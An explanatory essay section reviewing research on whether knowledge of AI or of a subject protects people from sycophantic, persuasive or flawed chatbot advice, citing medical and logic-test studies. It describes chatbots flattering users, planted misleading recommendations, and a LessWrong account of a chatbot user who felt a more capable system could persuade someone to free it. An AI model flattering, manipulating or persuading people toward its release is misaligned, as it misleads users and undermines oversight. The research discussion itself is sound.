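Heavy users learn about chatbots from experience rather than from explanations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about everything has probably seen it praise a dozen of her ideas, so she may have a better sense of how readily it gives praise than an engineer who rarely chats with it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, weekly AI users seemed to benefit more from a sycophantic chatbot's advice than occasional users did. But in Johnson and Gardner's earlier work, experienced computer users were the ones swayed by a computer's flattery.

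People can learn from experience only about the mistakes they discover. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a meeting, she will find out when nobody turns up. But if it overpraises her short story, she may never find out, and will remember the conversation as another time the chatbot helped. Heavy use might therefore make people better at catching factual errors and worse at discounting praise.

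Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, so researchers who treat heavy users as experts may often be studying people who understand the technology poorly.

### Knowing the subject

The evidence on topic knowledge is better. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive AI search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

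This is one of the few results in which any kind of knowledge weakened the effect of flattery. But people can come across a voting system without understanding it. Some of these people may already have made up their minds, in which case they would resist good information as well as bad.

People who tended to think of machines as accurate and objective were more susceptible to the slanted information, which supports the idea that part of a chatbot's influence comes from people seeing it as an oracle. But people who trusted AI more were less susceptible. This is hard to reconcile with Talk2AI, though the ranked-choice experiment has the advantage of randomly varying the slant.

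Medical research has examined topic experts more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

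| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The most experienced radiologists did hardly better than the beginners when the suggestions were good, but were right more than twice as often when the suggestions were bad, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Their experience helped them tell good advice from bad, not just resist advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study of about 20 radiology residents, also found that those further along in their training were much less likely to defer to an AI's misleading estimates.

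Experts on a subject presumably resist persuasion better because they can easily check claims about it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An experienced baker can see immediately that a chatbot's plan budgets too little for flour. An AI engineer knows that the chatbot might have got the cost wrong, but she would have to look it up.

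### Doctors with training in AI

Experts who also understand language models might resist best. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to judge the answers. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

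Doctors who received only sound recommendations from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the scores are averages over all six patients and the flawed recommendations lowered scores only for the patients they concerned, each one lowered that patient's score by about 28 points. If the doctors who never consulted ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss was about 40 points among those who did.

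So a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training together don't make people immune to flawed advice. But because every doctor had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether it helped. Without it, for example, doctors might have lost 25 points instead of 14. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

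All of this medical research is about over-reliance, where an AI gives a wrong answer without arguing for it at length. The results may not carry over to a chatbot that argues back. Within those limits, knowing the subject seems to protect people more than understanding how AI works. The comparison is a little unfair, since studies of topic knowledge mostly compare professionals at different career stages, while studies of AI knowledge often rely on a single survey question.

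Topic knowledge also helps less than it might because people mostly ask chatbots about subjects they don't know. A baker doesn't need to ask about flour, but she might ask about a lease or a rash, where she is a lay person. Knowledge of AI has only a small effect, but it would be more useful than that suggests if it protected people a little on every subject.

### Do people who know AI overrate themselves?

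In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but overestimated their score by about four. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people, which offered money for accurate self-assessment, had similar results.

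This could be the false security that critics of AI lessons worry about, or it could come from how Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy. They used 31 questions about what people thought they understood or could do. People who overrate themselves on logic problems are likely to overrate themselves on AI too, so high literacy scores and overconfidence would go together even if learning about AI had no effect on anyone's confidence. A multiple-choice test of AI knowledge would remove most of this problem.

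Also, the participants were judging how well they had solved problems, not how much ChatGPT had swayed them. An AI specialist could overestimate her logic score and still recognize when a chatbot is flattering her.

### Two people who knew how it worked

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing the company's language model LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language, and he came to believe that it was sentient. Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post in June 2022 that LaMDA had also changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

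In January 2023, a user called blaked posted "How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI" on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Blaked had worked in AI research and development, had studied AI safety for several years, and had been condescending about language models. Blaked nevertheless fell in love with a chatbot character after several days of conversation, and felt that a more capable system might have persuaded someone to free it.

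These cases show that technical knowledge isn't sufficient protection, but not how often it fails. Engineers who talk to a chatbot and feel nothing are unlikely to write about it or attract newspaper coverage. Google told the Post that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusions. This suggests that such reactions were rare, but the company had an interest in saying so, and others may have kept their thoughts to themselves. There was also no comparable group of lay people talking to LaMDA, so even an exact count of the engineers who reacted as Lemoine did wouldn't show whether technical knowledge had protected the rest.

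### Comparing experts fairly

Researchers can't randomly assign people to become AI engineers, so if AI engineers turned out to be hard to persuade, the reason might be that engineers in general are stubborn, well educated or good at arguing. One way to address this problem is to compare AI engineers with other professionals on subjects that only some of the participants know.

Suppose language-model engineers, pharmacists and structural engineers each discuss medicines and bridges with a chatbot that argues for false claims about both. The table uses invented figures to show how many points their beliefs might move on each topic.

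| Explanation | Language-model engineers | Pharmacists | Structural engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowing AI protects people | 6 and 6 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Only knowing the subject protects people | 10 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 10 and 4 |
| Both protect people | 6 and 6 | 4 and 10 | 10 and 4 |
| Engineers are harder to persuade in general | 6 and 6 | 10 and 10 | 6 and 6 |

Some participants should instead hear sound arguments for something true that they doubt, to show whether they can tell good arguments from bad or simply resist both. Everyone should take a test of AI knowledge, since some people who build software around language models know little about how developers train them. The researchers should record how often each participant uses chatbots, preferably from account records rather than memory. Before learning their results, participants should estimate how much the chatbot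 changed their views, which would show whether AI engineers overrate their resistance.

For flattery, all the participants could take part in the business-plan experiment proposed earlier, with plans for businesses outside their own fields.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough experts. A study of whether a chatbot persuades language-model engineers less than structural engineers would need four groups, because some engineers of each kind would have a neutral conversation for comparison. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people per group. Measuring beliefs beforehand could cut that to about 290, but researchers would still have to recruit nearly 600 people who build language models. Wilczyński and colleagues got 48 games from one conference, so the study would probably need the help of several AI companies.
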